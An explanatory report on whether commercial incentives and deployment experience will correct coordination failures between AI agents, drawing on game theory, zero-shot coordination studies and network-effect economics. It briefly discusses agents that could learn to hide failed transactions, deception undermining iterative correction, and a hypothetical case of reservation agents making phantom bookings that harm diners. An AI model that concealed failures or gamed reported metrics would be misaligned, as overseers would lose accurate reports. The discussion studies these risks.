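# Will Market Incentives and Deployment Experience Fix Coordination Failures Between AI Agents?

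## What is a coordination failure between AI agents?

A coordination failure between AI agents is a bad outcome that arises because the agents' actions do not fit together, even though each agent may do its own job well. For example, two delivery robots may keep sidestepping in the same direction in a corridor, which is harmless, or two driverless cars may swerve towards the same side of the road, which is dangerous. Game theorists studied such failures among people long before anyone built these machines. The problem now concerns AI because companies let software act on their behalf, and that software interacts with other companies' software. Some people expect commercial pressure and experience in use to correct these failures without much outside effort. Whether they are right depends largely on which failures they have in mind and what they mean by correcting them.

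### Agents, and why they meet

The Australian AI Safety Institute, in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), defines an AI agent as software that uses a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, like those behind ChatGPT) to plan and carry out its own actions towards a goal set by a person. The Gradient Institute, in *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*, contrasts this with a chatbot, which answers and then waits. An agent checks the results of its actions and changes course when the plan fails. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, surveyed 30 prominent products using stricter criteria. Each product had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, make changes on a computer as well as talk, and handle vague instructions on varied tasks.

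Agents from different developers meet because the people and firms that use them already deal with each other. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) describes a business whose agent places a purchase order and reaches the supplier's agent. It also describes an agent that searches the open web for the best price on materials and encounters sales agents and pricing bots, with no common rules and no way to verify who runs them. Consumers' agents may soon deal with companies' agents too. Meta and Sierra are drafting a standard under which a customer's personal agent could take a warranty claim to a company's agent, according to The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol*.

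Much of this is at an early stage. According to Exame's *Uma IA pode falar com a outra?* (2026), Anthropic gave agents to 69 of its employees, and the agents haggled over second-hand goods and closed 186 deals without consulting anyone on each decision, but that market was inside one company. At the end of 2025, only six of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed supported Agent2Agent, a standard that lets agents from different vendors find each other and hand over tasks. Such counts probably understate how often agents meet, since two agents can meet on a website or in a market without a shared standard.

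### Goals that match and goals that overlap

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts the failures by the agents' goals. In a common-interest setting, every agent ranks the possible outcomes in the same order. Two members of a team that wins or loses together meet this condition, at least if neither cares who scores. Two agents competing for a single prize do not, even though their goals are symmetrical, because each ranks its own win first.

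In a mixed-motive setting, the parties' goals partly overlap and partly conflict. For example, a buyer and a seller both gain from a sale but disagree about the price. *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit in a Cooperative AI Foundation course, classifies virtually all dealings between people as mixed-motive, including those in families and sports teams.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal miss it because their actions do not fit together. Conflict occurs in mixed-motive settings when agents reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another available one. Conflict in this sense includes wars and lawsuits, but also a fishing fleet emptying a lake without any hostility between the crews. Collusion is different because the agents do cooperate, but at the expense of outsiders. Hammond and colleagues cite German petrol stations, many of which adopted price-setting algorithms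 from 2017 onwards. Margins rose by 28% in places where two stations competed. Collusion matters little for the rest of this report, since helping the agents cooperate better would not fix it.

The border between miscoordination and conflict is blurry in practice. The Foundation's course gives the example of two friends who want to meet in town, cannot communicate, and prefer slightly different meeting places. This is strictly a mixed-motive setting, but if they miss each other, their different preferences are hardly the cause. Hammond and colleagues treat two driverless cars on one road as having approximately the same goal, because a collision would harm both far more than getting slightly ahead would benefit either.

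### Two cars on a narrow road

Suppose two cars meet head-on on a narrow road, with no rule about sides and no time to signal. Each can swerve to its own left or its own right. Because the cars face each other, two swerves to the left take them to opposite sides of the road and they pass. Two swerves to the right work equally well. If one car goes left and the other goes right, they end up on the same side and collide. Score a safe pass as 1 and a crash as 0 for each car:

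| | Car B swerves left | Car B swerves right |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A swerves left** | Both pass safely (1, 1) | Collision (0, 0) |
| **Car A swerves right** | Collision (0, 0) | Both pass safely (1, 1) |

The two numbers in each cell are equal, so this is a common-interest setting. Let *p* be the probability car A assigns to B swerving left. Swerving left then gives A an expected score of *p*, and swerving right gives 1 − *p*, so left is the better choice exactly when *p* is above one half. A can't determine *p* from the table because left and right are symmetric, and B has the same problem. If both choose at random, they crash half the time, even if both are excellent drivers, and a sharper camera or a faster planner would not change that rate.

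The agents can't tell from a crash how to improve, either. If only A changes sides next time, they pass, but if both do, they crash again. Hammond and colleagues discuss a general version of this problem, which they call credit assignment. When several agents learn at once, it is often unclear whose action produced the result.

Chess does not have this problem. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is a strategy that guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does, so a developer can train a program without knowing whom it will face. When drivers choose which side of the road to use, no strategy is safe with every partner. Everyone keeping left and everyone keeping right both work well, but drivers who follow different conventions can crash.

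A single message can remove it. If A transmits "I am going left" and B receives the message, B does best to go left, and A then has no reason to do anything else. A would gain nothing by lying, since A would crash too. Hammond and colleagues suggest this as a general solution for agents with the same goal, in which one announces its action and the rest follow. It works less well in mixed-motive settings, where the agents' goals partly conflict. If both cars want to be first across a one-lane bridge, A can announce "I am crossing first", but B can reply with the same claim.

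Even with identical goals, the announcement has to arrive in time, which rules it out for some split-second decisions. It also has to mean the same thing to both cars, which must agree on whose left "left" refers to. If both cars announce at once, some rule has to decide which message counts. The agents also have to recognise that there is something to agree on, which Hammond and colleagues think may not be obvious in an unfamiliar situation. They expect lasting difficulties where complexity, delay or privacy keeps agents from talking things through.

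### Partners who have never practised together

When nobody can announce anything, a convention can coordinate the parties instead. A convention is one of several workable patterns of behaviour that each party follows because it expects the others to follow it, such as driving on the right. It settles *p* before the cars meet. The pattern need not be better than the alternatives so long as everyone shares it, so different parties may adopt different conventions. If one car always goes left and the other always goes right, they crash every time, whereas they would crash half the time if each chose by coin toss.

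*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) examines how agents pick up such habits in training. Zero-shot coordination means working with a partner on first meeting, with no earlier practice and no time to learn during the encounter. One of the paper's motivating cases is a road where driverless cars from several firms have to deal with each other in novel situations every day.

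Their simplest test has ten identical levers and two players who cannot communicate. If both pull the same lever, they get 1 point; otherwise they get nothing. Strangers can only guess, so they match one time in ten and average 0.1. The researchers then cut the reward on one lever to 0.9. Agents trained by self-play, the usual method for cooperative tasks, in which an agent practises with itself, settled on one of the nine full-value levers. They scored 1.0 with their own training partner but nothing with agents from a separate training run that had settled on a different lever. Strangers choosing among the full-value levers would average only one ninth of a point, about 0.11, so their sensible choice is the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out.

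Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, randomly shuffles the interchangeable parts of the problem between the two partners during training, so they can't rely on arbitrary habits to coordinate. Agents trained this way chose the 0.9 lever and matched with strangers, but the strangers had also been trained with other-play, so independent designers would still have to agree on the same training method. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes another approach, training an agent with as varied a set of partners as possible, which requires less of the other side.

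Other-play also needs something that stands out. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a game in which two players must pick the same card out of five and other-play agents have no signal to go on. It proposes that each agent track where its partner is looking. People in this situation rely on shared background. Two friends who lose each other in New York, for example, can often guess where to look. Agents may share some background too. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems derived from the same model may reason about one another more easily.

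### An ambulance on a two-lane road

Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment with two AI drivers that had learned conflicting rules. In the simulation, an emergency vehicle approaches from behind on a two-lane road, and two cars have to clear a path for it. The team further trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. One learned American driving rules, under which drivers yield to the right, and the other learned Indian rules, under which they yield to the left. A separate vision model gave both drivers a written description of each road scene, and each driver chose a discrete move, such as changing to the right lane or holding its speed. The team counted a run as a failure if the moves conflicted and blocked the emergency vehicle.

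Two unspecialised copies of GPT-3.5 failed in 2 of 40 runs (5%). The American and Indian versions failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%), often because they yielded to different sides.

The gap is far too large to be luck, but the experimenters created the clash, so the result shows what clashing conventions do, not how often agents will have them. A real car would know which country it was in. Hammond and colleagues add that the set-up leaves out complex sensors and continuous steering. They report no runs with two models trained on the same country's rules, which would have shown whether the extra training made the models worse drivers in general. The 5% is also less reassuring than it looks because both drivers in those runs were the same model, and two copies of one model probably tend to choose the same side, much like a self-play agent with its training partner. GPT-3.5 is now several generations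 old, and newer experiments have given much stronger models harder tests. Greater ability should help when there is a clue to find or a message to send, but it doesn't help two strangers choose the same lever from ten identical ones.

### What would count as fixed?

A prediction that developers will fix miscoordination can mean that everyday failures will become rare. Anyone with access to the records can check this by counting, for example, botched orders per thousand. This version of the prediction is the easiest to defend, because frequent failures annoy customers and leave plenty of evidence. Hammond and colleagues themselves expect miscoordination to recede as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others.

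It can also mean that the rare remaining failures do only bounded harm, and a falling count is little evidence of that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies' agents fail in one encounter out of 100 and each failure costs $10. The average loss is 10 cents per encounter. The companies then cut failures to one in a million, but each remaining failure costs $1 million. Failures are now 10,000 times rarer, but the average loss has risen to $1 per encounter.

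Or it can mean that a new agent can start working among existing ones without causing accidents. The self-play agents in the lever game always coordinated with their own partners but failed with the first stranger. An agent that can work with strangers may have to accept a lower reward, as the other-play agents did when they took 0.9 points instead of the available 1.0. An update that changes an existing agent's habits can also make it a newcomer, even to partners it has worked with for years.

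## Why might markets and experience be enough to fix it?

Developers fix many faults in their products without prompting from governments or charities, because customers complain and can take their money elsewhere. The sceptical case is that market incentives and deployment feedback will fix miscoordination in the same way, without special outside effort, much as drivers came to share the road. Deployment feedback is what developers learn from failures in real use, and the corrections they make as a result. Outside effort is work that developers and their customers would not do or pay for themselves, such as charity-funded research or government rules.

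At its strongest, the case has five premises:

1. Customers want agents that work together, so developers profit from supplying them.
2. More capable agents communicate better and predict one another better, so they fail together less often.
3. When agents do fail together, someone able to fix the fault finds out and bears the cost.
4. Failures are frequent enough and mild enough for developers to learn from them before a disaster.
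5. Corrections arrive before the harm spreads.

If all five hold, miscoordination needs little outside effort.

Under premise 2, agents avoid failures, so nothing needs correcting. The other four premises describe how failures get corrected when they do happen. Someone notices the failure and bears the loss, which gives them a reason to fix the fault, and the fix comes in time. If any of these four premises is false, this correction breaks down. None of the people named below defends the whole case. Most hold one or two premises, often with conditions.

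### Why shared goals make the fix easy

Suppose two firms' cars keep colliding on narrow roads because they follow different conventions, and one firm reprograms its cars to match the other's. Neither firm would then gain by switching conventions alone, because its cars would start crashing again. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, and it needs no inspectors or penalties to last.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario set on a Friday evening in 2027. Three competing AI reservation systems in San Francisco learn to make phantom bookings to secure more tables for their own users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, and hundreds of people can't get dinner. Everyone would be better off without phantom bookings, but a system that gives them up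 alone loses tables to its rivals. An agreement to stop would need someone to catch systems that broke it.

The sceptical case is about miscoordination and is much weaker for conflict. Hammond and colleagues note that greater general ability may make conflict and collusion worse, because the agents' own goals are at odds with the outcome everyone else wants. A smarter reservation system, for example, might be better at making phantom bookings.

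Two cars can share a goal even if their makers' interests differ slightly. If switching sides costs a firm $1 million in new software and testing, each firm would prefer that the other switch. But if the crashes cost each firm $10 million a year, either would rather pay to switch than let them continue, so the firms have good reason to strike a deal.

### Premise 1: Developers profit from agents that work together

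OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, describes the commercial incentives. Safe products are usually profitable, since few people would buy a car whose brakes didn't work. A company that makes USB connectors gains little by departing from the USB standard, because its connectors would then fit few devices. An agent that can't place orders with most suppliers' agents has a similar problem.

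However, Askell, Brundage and Clark mainly argue that market incentives may not be enough. When several companies race to market, each may prefer to release a safe system but believe it would lose too much by arriving late. They expect this mostly where outside regulation is weak. One of their contrasting examples is the airline industry, where governments investigate every incident in detail and all companies benefit commercially from passengers' confidence.

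A buyer can also check the brakes and the connectors, but may not be able to check an agent. A driver finds out within a minute whether the brakes work. A company choosing a purchasing agent can try it with its three main suppliers, but can't easily find out how it would treat an unfamiliar agent during a shortage. Premise 1 would fail if customers couldn't tell well-coordinated agents from badly coordinated ones before buying, or if developers earned more by keeping their agents incompatible.

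It is possible to favour markets without relying on them alone. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes markets as a natural way to set incentives for large groups of interacting agents, but makes market design only one of four layers of defence, along with basic safety in each agent, monitoring and regulation. Somebody also has to design the market, and some of that work comes from outside it.

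### Premise 2: More capable agents coordinate better

Hammond and colleagues are the clearest source for this premise. They expect miscoordination to recede as AI systems become more capable, though they add that it may still be a risk in the near term. They work on the dangers of interacting agents, so they have no obvious motive to understate the problem. However, their report has more than 40 authors, and it states that they do not all endorse every claim.

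Two language models can talk in ordinary language without first agreeing on a code, so fewer coordination failures should come from an inability to communicate. Some models also appear able to reason about what others believe and intend. Hammond and colleagues cite experiments by Köster and colleagues in which agents that learned by trial and error established conventions and switched between them, even when coordinating meant doing somewhat worse on their own objectives. Since agents with the same goal have no reason to lie to each other, any gain in communication should help.

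Trivedi and colleagues dispute what they call an "implicit bet" that more capability will eventually bring cooperation, as it brought better reasoning and coding. They object to how developers train and test models. In the standard mathematical model of a single agent, the probability of reaching situation *s′* after taking action *a* in situation *s* is fixed, P(*s′* | *s*, *a*). Once other people and programs observe the agent and adapt to it, that probability also depends on the agent's own strategy. Test scores from an environment that doesn't react to the agent are then weak evidence of how it will perform in one that does.

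Most of their examples, like the phantom bookings, involve clashing goals. When agents share a goal, a partner who adapts usually helps. Their point that a group can get stuck in a stable but poor pattern carries over better to shared goals. Suppose two cars that both keep left score 1 each, while two that both keep right score 0.9, perhaps because that side of the road is rougher. If everybody already keeps right, a car that moves left alone scores 0. A cleverer car keeps right too, because it correctly predicts that the others will. Hammond and colleagues' definition counts this as miscoordination, to the extent that the agents fall short of the best available outcome. The cars could agree to switch together, which is easy for two cars but hard for a million.

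The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind is an author of both, and Hammond and colleagues' prediction is about agents whose goals match or nearly match. If newer models failed with unfamiliar partners as often as older ones did, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

### Premise 3: Someone who can fix the fault finds out and pays

This premise is most likely to hold when one company runs all the agents involved. Hammond and colleagues think agents with identical goals are most likely to arise this way. If a retailer's stock agent and ordering agent fail to coordinate and order too much, the retailer sees the surplus in its own warehouse and pays for it. It can then repair the agents or threaten to leave the supplier that built them.

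Across companies, the case for market incentives depends on whether anyone can trace the harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect society to manage AI much as it managed earlier technologies, and recommend resilience as the general approach to catastrophic risks. According to Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary of the essay, they think market incentives can favour safety where it is clear who caused the harm and the law has settled who is liable. They cite aviation and self-driving cars as examples, and social media as an example of what happens where those conditions are missing.

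It is unclear which group interacting agents belong to. *Distributional AGI Safety* refers to a "problem of many hands", in which so many parties contribute to an outcome that accountability is hard to trace. The Australian AI Safety Institute lists a related risk, that the agents' reasoning and decisions are spread across several systems with no single record of the whole. Even a perfect record would not be enough for premise 3, because the person reading it must also be able to change the faulty agent and have a reason to. Suppose a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent between them order the same goods twice, causing a third firm to miss its delivery. The third firm bears the loss but can't change either agent.

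### Premises 4 and 5: Lessons come early and corrections come in time

AI companies call their version of these two premises iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and using what happens to make the next one safer. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (early 2025), OpenAI explains that it used to picture artificial general intelligence (AI able to do all the mental work a person can) as a sudden event. On that view, the only way to practise was to treat weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it at first held back GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. If that is right, small failures should come before large ones, which is roughly what premise 4 requires.

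OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a case where this worked. Limited internal use of a model exposed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and safeguards from those failures, and then restored limited access. The conditions were favourable because one company owned the model, watched its use and could switch it off. When two companies' agents interact, no single company can pause both sides.

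OpenAI also qualifies the principle, saying that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones, and that the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialised. According to Fortune (2025), Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 OpenAI article and is a former head of policy research at the company, argued that the 2025 post subtly tips OpenAI towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If he is right, learning from deployment can become a reason to postpone precautions until something has gone wrong.

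OpenAI has since moved towards requiring proof beforehand. In a November 2026 essay, covered in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, it proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. It also wants shared standards so that cautious companies don't lose out. It says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", which counts against the view that competition alone will reward care.

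All of these statements concern AI safety in general, so they support premises 4 and 5 for joint failures only by analogy. Premise 4 would be false for a failure that was a disaster the first time it happened. Speed threatens premise 5, and the Australian AI Safety Institute warns of agents that act faster, and at greater scale, than human reviewers can meaningfully check. Corrections can be quick too. Trivedi and colleagues point out that a change that takes an organisation months may take days with AI, but they expect laws, habits and skills to still take months or years to change.

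### When trial and error does not work

The best-known argument against relying on this loop is John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, grants that trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again works well in most technical fields. But he argues that if AI wipes out humanity, it will probably be because something broke the loop.

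Sometimes people hide the problem. Wentworth imagines an executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop the software from reporting errors, and it fails silently. Sometimes the harm takes too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but the damage took decades of large-scale use to show, and no laboratory test would have revealed it. And sometimes nobody thinks to check for a danger. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator for home garages that works as advertised, but nobody has asked whether a buyer could turn it into a bomb.

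Not all of these examples apply to miscoordination. A collision between two cars is hard to hide, and everybody agrees that it is bad. The fusion generator is the closest parallel, since two agents can deal with each other smoothly for years without revealing how they would behave in circumstances that have never arisen. Agents could also learn to hide problems if a company rewarded them for reporting few failed transactions.

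Max Harms, another alignment researcher, replied in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) by asking whether people could start with an AI that mostly accepts human correction and improve it step by step until it does so reliably. He agrees with Wentworth that the attempt would probably fail but denies that anyone can know this in advance. He roughly estimates a 25% chance that a sudden jump in ability ruins the attempt, a 50% chance that deception does, and a 70% chance that confusion about the goal does. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. He also thinks that many fields make progress despite similar problems.

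In a comment under Harms's essay, someone who appears to be Wentworth replies that such fields progress because they have ways around the problem, such as market feedback, which can work as long as a reasonable share of customers can recognise the faults. This is a sizeable concession to the sceptical case, because customers recognise botched orders and missed deliveries but can't recognise an interaction fault, a hidden defect in how two or more agents behave together, until the right circumstances expose it.

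Trial and error can also work partially. It may remove most faults, or it may be able to remove a fault only with more attempts than it gets. A common interest makes each attempt more likely to succeed, because nobody is trying to undo the last correction, but it doesn't limit the damage from a failed attempt.

### A strong version and a weak version

The strong version of the sceptical case is that markets and experience will fix all serious miscoordination, and the weak version is that they will fix most of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 ways for agents from different developers to fail together, and that better agents avoid half of them. The feedback loop has to deal with the other 500. If premises 1, 3, 4 and 5 each hold independently for 90% of those, all four hold for 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The loop then fixes about 328 failures and leaves 172. About 83% of the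 original 1,000 are gone, so in this example the weak version is true and the strong version is false.

The premises probably aren't independent, because a failure that gives no warning is also one that nobody has found or paid for. In the extreme case, all four premises are false for the same tenth of the 500 failures, and the loop fixes 450 and leaves only 50. But nobody has noticed those 50, and the first sign of any of them may be a disaster.

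The strong version implies that little outside effort is needed. The weak version implies this only if the remaining failures do limited harm or outsiders would be no better than developers at finding them. A funder could accept the weak version and still pay for research on those failures. One serious failure that persisted despite years of complaints would refute the strong version, but testing the weak version requires counting failures, including those nobody has discovered yet.

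## Do rival companies gain by making their agents compatible?

Premise 1 is that customers want agents that work together and that developers profit by supplying them. The first part is probably true. Whether developers profit depends on who gets the gains from compatibility, which economists have studied for decades in the markets for telephones, computers and internet connections.

The starting point is the network effect, which means that a product becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. A telephone is worthless if nobody else has one, and an agent that places orders is more useful when it can deal with more suppliers' agents. If two firms' products work together, their customers form one large network instead of two separate ones.

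### Why a large company may refuse

Suppose firm A has 80 users and firm B has 20, and each user gains *b* for every user they can reach, counting themselves. While the products are incompatible, A's product is worth 60*b* more to a user than B's, so A can charge 60*b* more without losing anyone. Once the products are compatible, every user can reach all 100, so nobody has a reason to pay extra for A.

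| | Incompatible | Compatible |
|---|---|---|
| Value to each of A's 80 users | 80*b* | 100*b* |
| Value to each of B's 20 users | 20*b* | 100*b* |
| Total value | 6,800*b* | 10,000*b* |
| Extra price A can charge per user | 60*b* | 0 |
| A's income from the extra price | 4,800*b* | 0 |

Compatibility would create 3,200*b* of new value, but A would lose 4,800*b*, so A refuses. If B's price doesn't change, each user of either firm would gain 80*b*. That is 8,000*b* in all, of which 4,800*b* would come out of A's income.

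The agents can share a goal while their makers' interests differ, as with the car firms that each wanted the other to switch sides. But here the difference is large enough for A to refuse, so the agents' shared goal doesn't show that their makers will pay to have them work together.

Katz and Shapiro (1985) reached this result in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, using a more general model where customers differ in how much they want the product and each additional user adds less value than the one before. Firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would increase the combined gains of firms and customers. Firms with small networks or weak reputations tend to favour it, sometimes even when its costs to society exceed its benefits.

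A small firm can create more compatibility than is good for society because it may not need anyone's permission. A shared standard requires the agreement of every firm that adopts it, so the largest firm can block it. But a firm can build an adapter alone, as Honeywell did in the 1960s when it wrote a program that let its mainframe computers run software made for IBM's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adapter costs a small firm, B, $5 million and raises its profit by $8 million before that cost, while the profit of its larger rival, A, falls by $7 million and customers gain $2 million. B builds the adapter because the added profit exceeds the cost. Society gains only $3 million (8 − 7 + 2) for the $5 million spent, since most of B's gain is business taken from A.

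Katz and Shapiro also find that firms may fail to choose full compatibility when it would be worthwhile overall, even if they can pay one another freely. The firms weigh the cost against their own joint profit, which leaves out the benefit to customers. This result assumes that compatibility has a one-off cost. If it also makes each unit more expensive to produce, firms may even welcome compatibility because it leads them to sell less at a higher price.

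### What changes when the assumptions change

The 80/20 example makes four assumptions that may not hold: the firms have equal costs, the split of users stays the same, neither firm pays the other, and each user has only one agent.

If the firms can pay each other, A may no longer refuse to connect. Suppose A connects for a fee of 60*b* for each of B's users. B adds the fee to its price, and A can keep charging 60*b* more than B's old price. A now collects 6,000*b* instead of 4,800*b*, and every user is 20*b* better off. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that ownership and contracts can deal with many network effects in this way. However, Katz and Shapiro warn that per-user fees can work like a cartel by discouraging sales, and here A does get most of what users could have gained. The contract must also state what A has to supply. It is easy to write a term requiring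 A to accept messages in a given format, but hard to write one requiring it to behave sensibly towards B's agents when something unexpected happens.

If users switch easily, the market may not stay split. A could cut its extra charge to 59*b*, and all of B's users would then be better off with A. One firm would run the whole network, so everyone could reach everyone without any agreement between firms. The largest firm doesn't have to be the best one. In Katz and Shapiro's model, customers who expect a firm to dominate will pay more for its product, which can be enough to make it dominant.

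New customers complicate A's decision, because a better connection attracts more of them to both firms. *Connectivity in the Commercial Internet* (Crémer, Rey and Tirole, 1999) models this trade-off for internet backbones, the long-distance networks that carry traffic between smaller ones. Each backbone has customers tied to it by contract and competes for new ones. A poor connection between two backbones reduces demand for both, but it hurts the smaller one more, because its customers rely more on reaching the other side. If connecting costs nothing, the larger firm prefers a perfect connection when its lead is small and no connection when its lead is big. Its preference prevails because the link's quality is the lower of the two levels the firms choose.

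Crémer and colleagues wrote with the 1998 merger of WorldCom and MCI in mind. Each company owned one of the four largest internet backbones, and American and European authorities feared that the merged company would degrade its connections with everyone else. They let the merger proceed only after the companies had sold about half of their internet assets. In the model, four backbones of equal size have no reason to degrade their connections. If two of them merge, the new firm still doesn't gain by cutting off both remaining rivals, but it can gain by cutting off one. The merged firm's customers can then reach three quarters of the customers already under contract. Customers of the rival it stays connected to can reach all of them, and customers of the rival it cuts off can reach only half. If network effects are strong enough, the rival that is cut off attracts no new customers. The paper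 is theoretical and doesn't measure what backbones did. Crémer and colleagues had advised GTE, a competing backbone company, on the merger.

A large agent developer could follow a shared standard and still have its agents answer one rival's agents slowly or incompletely while answering most partners promptly. Adopting a standard is therefore weak evidence that a company's agents serve every partner equally well.

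Firms of similar size have much less reason to refuse compatibility. If A and B each had 50 users, compatibility would double the total value from 5,000*b* to 10,000*b*, and neither firm would lose the extra it could charge for having a larger network. Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington (2009) find that firms starting from similar positions choose compatibility as long as network effects are not too strong. They also find that if one firm pulls ahead and makes its product incompatible, the smaller firm cuts its prices to win customers until both want compatibility again. It is unclear whether companies offering AI agents are similar enough in size for this to apply. Nearly all the products in the 2025 index run on models from three companies, which suggests fairly equal rivals. But the network that matters may belong to an online shop or an office-software supplier whose agents millions of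 people already have to deal with, and one company could be far ahead in that market.

Users can also have several agents at once. In the 80/20 example, a user of B who added A's agent would reach 80 more people for B's price plus 60*b*, and a user of A who added B's agent would reach 20 more people for B's price. Both purchases are worthwhile if B's price is below 20*b*. If all of A's users added B's agent, B's network would reach everybody, and A could no longer charge extra. The economist Nicholas Economides makes this kind of argument about the internet backbone. He thinks a backbone is very unlikely to profit from degrading its connections, partly because service providers and large websites connect to several backbones and partly because new firms can enter easily.

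Crémer and colleagues are less optimistic. In their model, each network charges for the customers that only it can reach, so the large network is expensive to add and the small one brings little benefit. Many customers therefore stay with one. Customers who already use both can even make the large firm more willing to cut the link between the networks, because it loses less by doing so. Whether users will add a second AI agent probably depends on who they are. A shopper can try one in minutes, but a company that has connected an agent to its accounts, contracts and stock records can't add another so easily. Two agents acting for the same company can also fail to coordinate with each other.

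Much of this literature expects private choices to fall short. Besen and Farrell (1994), in *Choosing How to Compete*, note that firms may disagree about whether to battle to establish a standard or compete within one, and that either side may get its way. Farrell and Klemperer, in *Coordination and Lock-In*, conclude that firms probably seek incompatibility too often because it is often more profitable, especially for dominant firms. They favour "thoughtfully pro-compatibility public policy". Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in the 1980s that even firms that all prefer a new standard can get stuck with an old one when none is sure that the others would follow if it moved first.

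Premise 1 is thus most plausible for small developers and rivals of similar size, and least plausible for a company with a large and lasting lead. When a company refuses to connect its agents to a rival's, users lose the benefit of dealing with each other, but the refusal isn't a miscoordination, because agents that never meet can't fail together. Joint failures are more likely where companies connect their agents, or where agents deal with each other through ordinary websites that weren't designed for it.

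### What a buyer can check

So far, "compatible" has meant interface compatibility, where two agents can exchange messages and call each other's functions. Behavioural compatibility means that they also act in ways that fit together, including in situations their message format doesn't cover.

Suppose a buyer's agent orders 500 pumps and the supplier has only 300. The supplier's agent replies "partially confirmed", meaning it will send 300 now and 200 next month. The buyer's agent takes this as a refusal and orders 500 pumps elsewhere. Every message was in the correct format and each agent acted reasonably, but the buyer ends up with 1,000 pumps. The two agents may have handled thousands of earlier orders without trouble while the supplier had enough stock.

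A buyer can test an interface in an afternoon by sending an order and seeing whether the other agent accepts it. Testing how agents behave together takes far more work. Twenty agents make 190 pairs, and trying each pair in 50 unusual situations takes 9,500 trials. Updating one agent requires another 950 trials, because that agent belongs to 19 of the pairs. These trials still cover only the situations the testers thought of.

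*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains that markets reward safety when buyers know how safe a product is, either before release or from the harm it does afterwards. Buyers who can't assess the risk can't adjust what they pay. The paper compares AI with aviation software, which passengers have no way to evaluate directly.

Suppose extra testing with unfamiliar partners adds $10 a year to the cost of an agent and saves its user an average of $30 in botched deals. An informed buyer would pay the extra $10. But a buyer who can't tell the tested agent from an untested one will pay the same for both, so the careful developer earns $10 less per customer. It would do better to spend the money on supporting another message format, which it can advertise.

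The developer may not know either. Askell and colleagues point out that companies that are overconfident about their own systems will also spend too little on safety. It is especially hard for a developer to judge how its agent will behave with a rival's, since it can't inspect the rival's agent.

Buyers can partly get around this by asking other customers, demanding a contract that compensates them for failures, or relying on an independent tester. These methods work best for failures that have already happened to someone. Askell and colleagues warn that learning from failures after release leaves buyers and the public exposed to harm, particularly if a failure is irreversible.

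### Losses that fall on outsiders

Even perfectly informed buyers may have no reason to pay for safety that protects someone else. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker an externality. Askell and colleagues use the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles with a possible brake fault. A brake failure could have injured the people in the car, who had a reason to care about brakes when they chose it, but also pedestrians and other drivers, who had no part in the purchase.

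Suppose two companies' agents sometimes get stuck in a loop, each rebooking the same lorries and filling a haulage firm's schedule with bookings that are never used. The loop costs the two companies $2,000 a year in wasted fees and costs other customers, who can't get lorries, $50,000. A fix costs $10,000. The two companies save money by leaving the fault alone, although the fix would prevent losses of more than five times what it costs. Both may already know what is wrong, so better information wouldn't help.

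Liability law can close this gap if a court can make the companies pay for the $50,000, which is harder when two companies caused the harm together. Askell and colleagues add that a company can't pay more than it has. A firm worth $5 million has no more financial reason to prevent a $500 million disaster than a $5 million one, since either would bankrupt it. Regulation can set a minimum level of safety before any harm occurs. But they think it is difficult to get right for AI, because regulators need detailed technical knowledge and companies can move to other countries.

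### When one firm pays and every firm benefits

Some of the work that would prevent joint failures is useful to every developer, whoever pays for it. Suppose five developers could each save $2 million a year if they had a shared collection of known joint failures and a set of test agents to practise against. Maintaining both would cost $6 million a year. No firm would pay $6 million alone to save $2 million, but if all five split the cost, each would pay $1.2 million and come out ahead. Katz and Shapiro describe a similar problem with adapters, where the firm that builds one also benefits a rival that paid nothing.

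To share the cost, each firm must trust the others to do their part. Askell and colleagues analyse this problem with a simple game. It fits joint testing well because finding and repairing a fault between two agents often takes both developers. In the table, each firm either tests its agents thoroughly with the other's or skips the work and releases sooner. The scores are invented, and Firm A's is listed first.

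| | Firm B tests | Firm B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests** | 4, 4 | −2, 1 |
| **Firm A skips** | 1, −2 | 0, 0 |

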